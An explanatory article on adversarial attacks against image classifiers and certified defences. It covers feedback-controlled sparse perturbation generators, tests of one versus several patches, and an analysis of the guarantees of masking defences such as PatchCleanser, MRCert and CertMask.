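An attacker who can't query the target may also do worse by changing more pixels. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) studies generators, networks trained to produce a mask and a perturbation for any picture. The generator learns by attacking ResNet-50, and the attacker hopes the altered pictures will fool other classifiers too. Density is the share of pixels that change, not the number of separate regions.

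A generator's training loss includes a penalty on the number of changed pixels, and its weight is usually fixed for long stretches of training. Song and Jung adjust the weight after each pass through the training pictures, according to the error

`e = (current density − target density) / target density`

With a target density of 10%, a density of 15% gives an error of 0.5 and raises the penalty, while a density of 5% gives an error of −0.5 and lowers it. A momentum term carries part of each adjustment into the next.

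They compared the results with the white-box attack PGD0, also run on ResNet-50. All the attacks aimed to change about 10% of pixels, by at most 10/255. The last column averages over all ten target networks and counts a success only if the attack changed no more than 10% of that particular picture:

| Attack | Average density | Five other convolutional networks | Five transformers | All ten, 10% limit per picture |
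|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| GPG generator | 11.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.8% | 42.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| TSAA generator | 10.9% | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| TSAA with feedback | 10.0% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |

Feedback improved both generators and lowered their density, but it made them worse against some networks, including Inception v3 and VGG-16. When Song and Jung added random pixels to the masks of generators trained with feedback, the success rate on other networks fell in every run. The generators had learned which pixels to leave unchanged, and the extra changes probably interfered with the useful ones.

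PGD0 and the ordinary generators swap order in the last column. Over 60% of the individual perturbations from GPG and TSAA exceeded the 10% limit, even though the averages were close to it. STROKE's area limit had the same weakness. Curves of success against area or count are comparable only if every attack must meet the limit on each image.

### Guarantees for one patch and for several

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given kind can change its answer on a particular image. The proof requires an assumption about how many patches the attacker may use. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) both test a single square patch, as is usual.

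One type of defence classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. Suppose it uses 224 vertical bands, each 19 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. At worst, it moves 50 votes from the right label to the runner-up, so the right label still wins if it led by more than 100 votes.

Four patches, each 16 pixels wide, cover the same 1,024 pixels in total. Each patch touches 34 bands, and if the patches lie far enough apart, together they touch 136. The right label would then have to lead by more than 272 votes, but there are only 224, so this method can no longer guarantee anything.

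Tests on defended networks show a smaller effect. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, placed LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures and compared several small patches with one large patch of the same total area. They report these robust accuracies in percent for their own defence, which filters out suspicious areas before voting, and for three older voting defences:

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet-50 with voting |
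|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| One of 2% | 46.7 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 18.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 20.1 |

When patches covered 2% of the image in total, one large patch did more damage than two small ones to all four defences. At 4%, four small patches did more damage to the three older defences, but they still did less damage to Filtered-ViT. These figures need independent confirmation. Filtered-ViT's accuracy on supposedly unaltered pictures varied between 67.5% and 85.1% with the patch setting, which should not happen if those pictures contain no patches.

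Masking defences try to cover the patch instead of outvoting it. The method in *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses a set of masks large enough that at least one of them hides any patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. The guarantee holds for a picture if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks:

1. Apply each mask separately to the incoming picture. If all the answers agree, return that label.
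2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combine it with every other mask.
3. Return that mask's answer if all these combinations agree with it. If no such mask passes the test, return the majority answer.

The mask that hides the patch passes the test, because adding a second mask still leaves an image the attacker has not affected. A mask that leaves the patch visible and produces a wrong label fails, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right label.

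One mask can't hide two patches in different places. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the defence then needs one pair of masks to remove the patches and another pair to check the answer, for a total of four masks at a time. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, each patch is 32 pixels wide, and a grid of 36 masks, each 72 pixels wide, covers every patch position. These masks form 630 different pairs but 58,905 different sets of four. Two masks can hide up to 21% of the picture and four can hide up to 41%, so fewer pictures will keep the right label under every combination. If the defence assumes one patch and the attacker uses two, the attack may still fail, but the proof no longer applies.

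*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a defence with 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against one patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser on the same type of transformer. The defence applies only one mask at a time, and the masks are placed so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

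This rule may not guarantee the right answer. Suppose there are 100 masks and k is 6. The six masks that hide the patch give "stop". If the attacker makes 93 of the others give "yield" but lets one give "stop", then "stop" appears seven times and the rule returns "yield". The paper's theorems show that the masks cover every patch position, but that doesn't rule out this case. CertMask's 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that *PatchCURE* (2023) lists for a one-mask defence that only detects attacks and doesn't recover the label. It may therefore measure a weaker property than PatchCleanser's figure does.

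The assumed number of patches can matter even when the attacker uses only one. When a defence is in use, an incoming picture may already contain a patch. To certify its answer, the defence has to cover every picture that differs from the incoming one by a patch, and if the incoming picture already has one, some of these have two. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking defences can never certify a picture whose patch has changed the classifier's label, even when they recover the right label. MRCert instead tries increasing numbers of masks to determine whether the picture contains no patches, one, or more than one. It certified 35.1% of attacked ImageNet pictures for patches 16 pixels wide.
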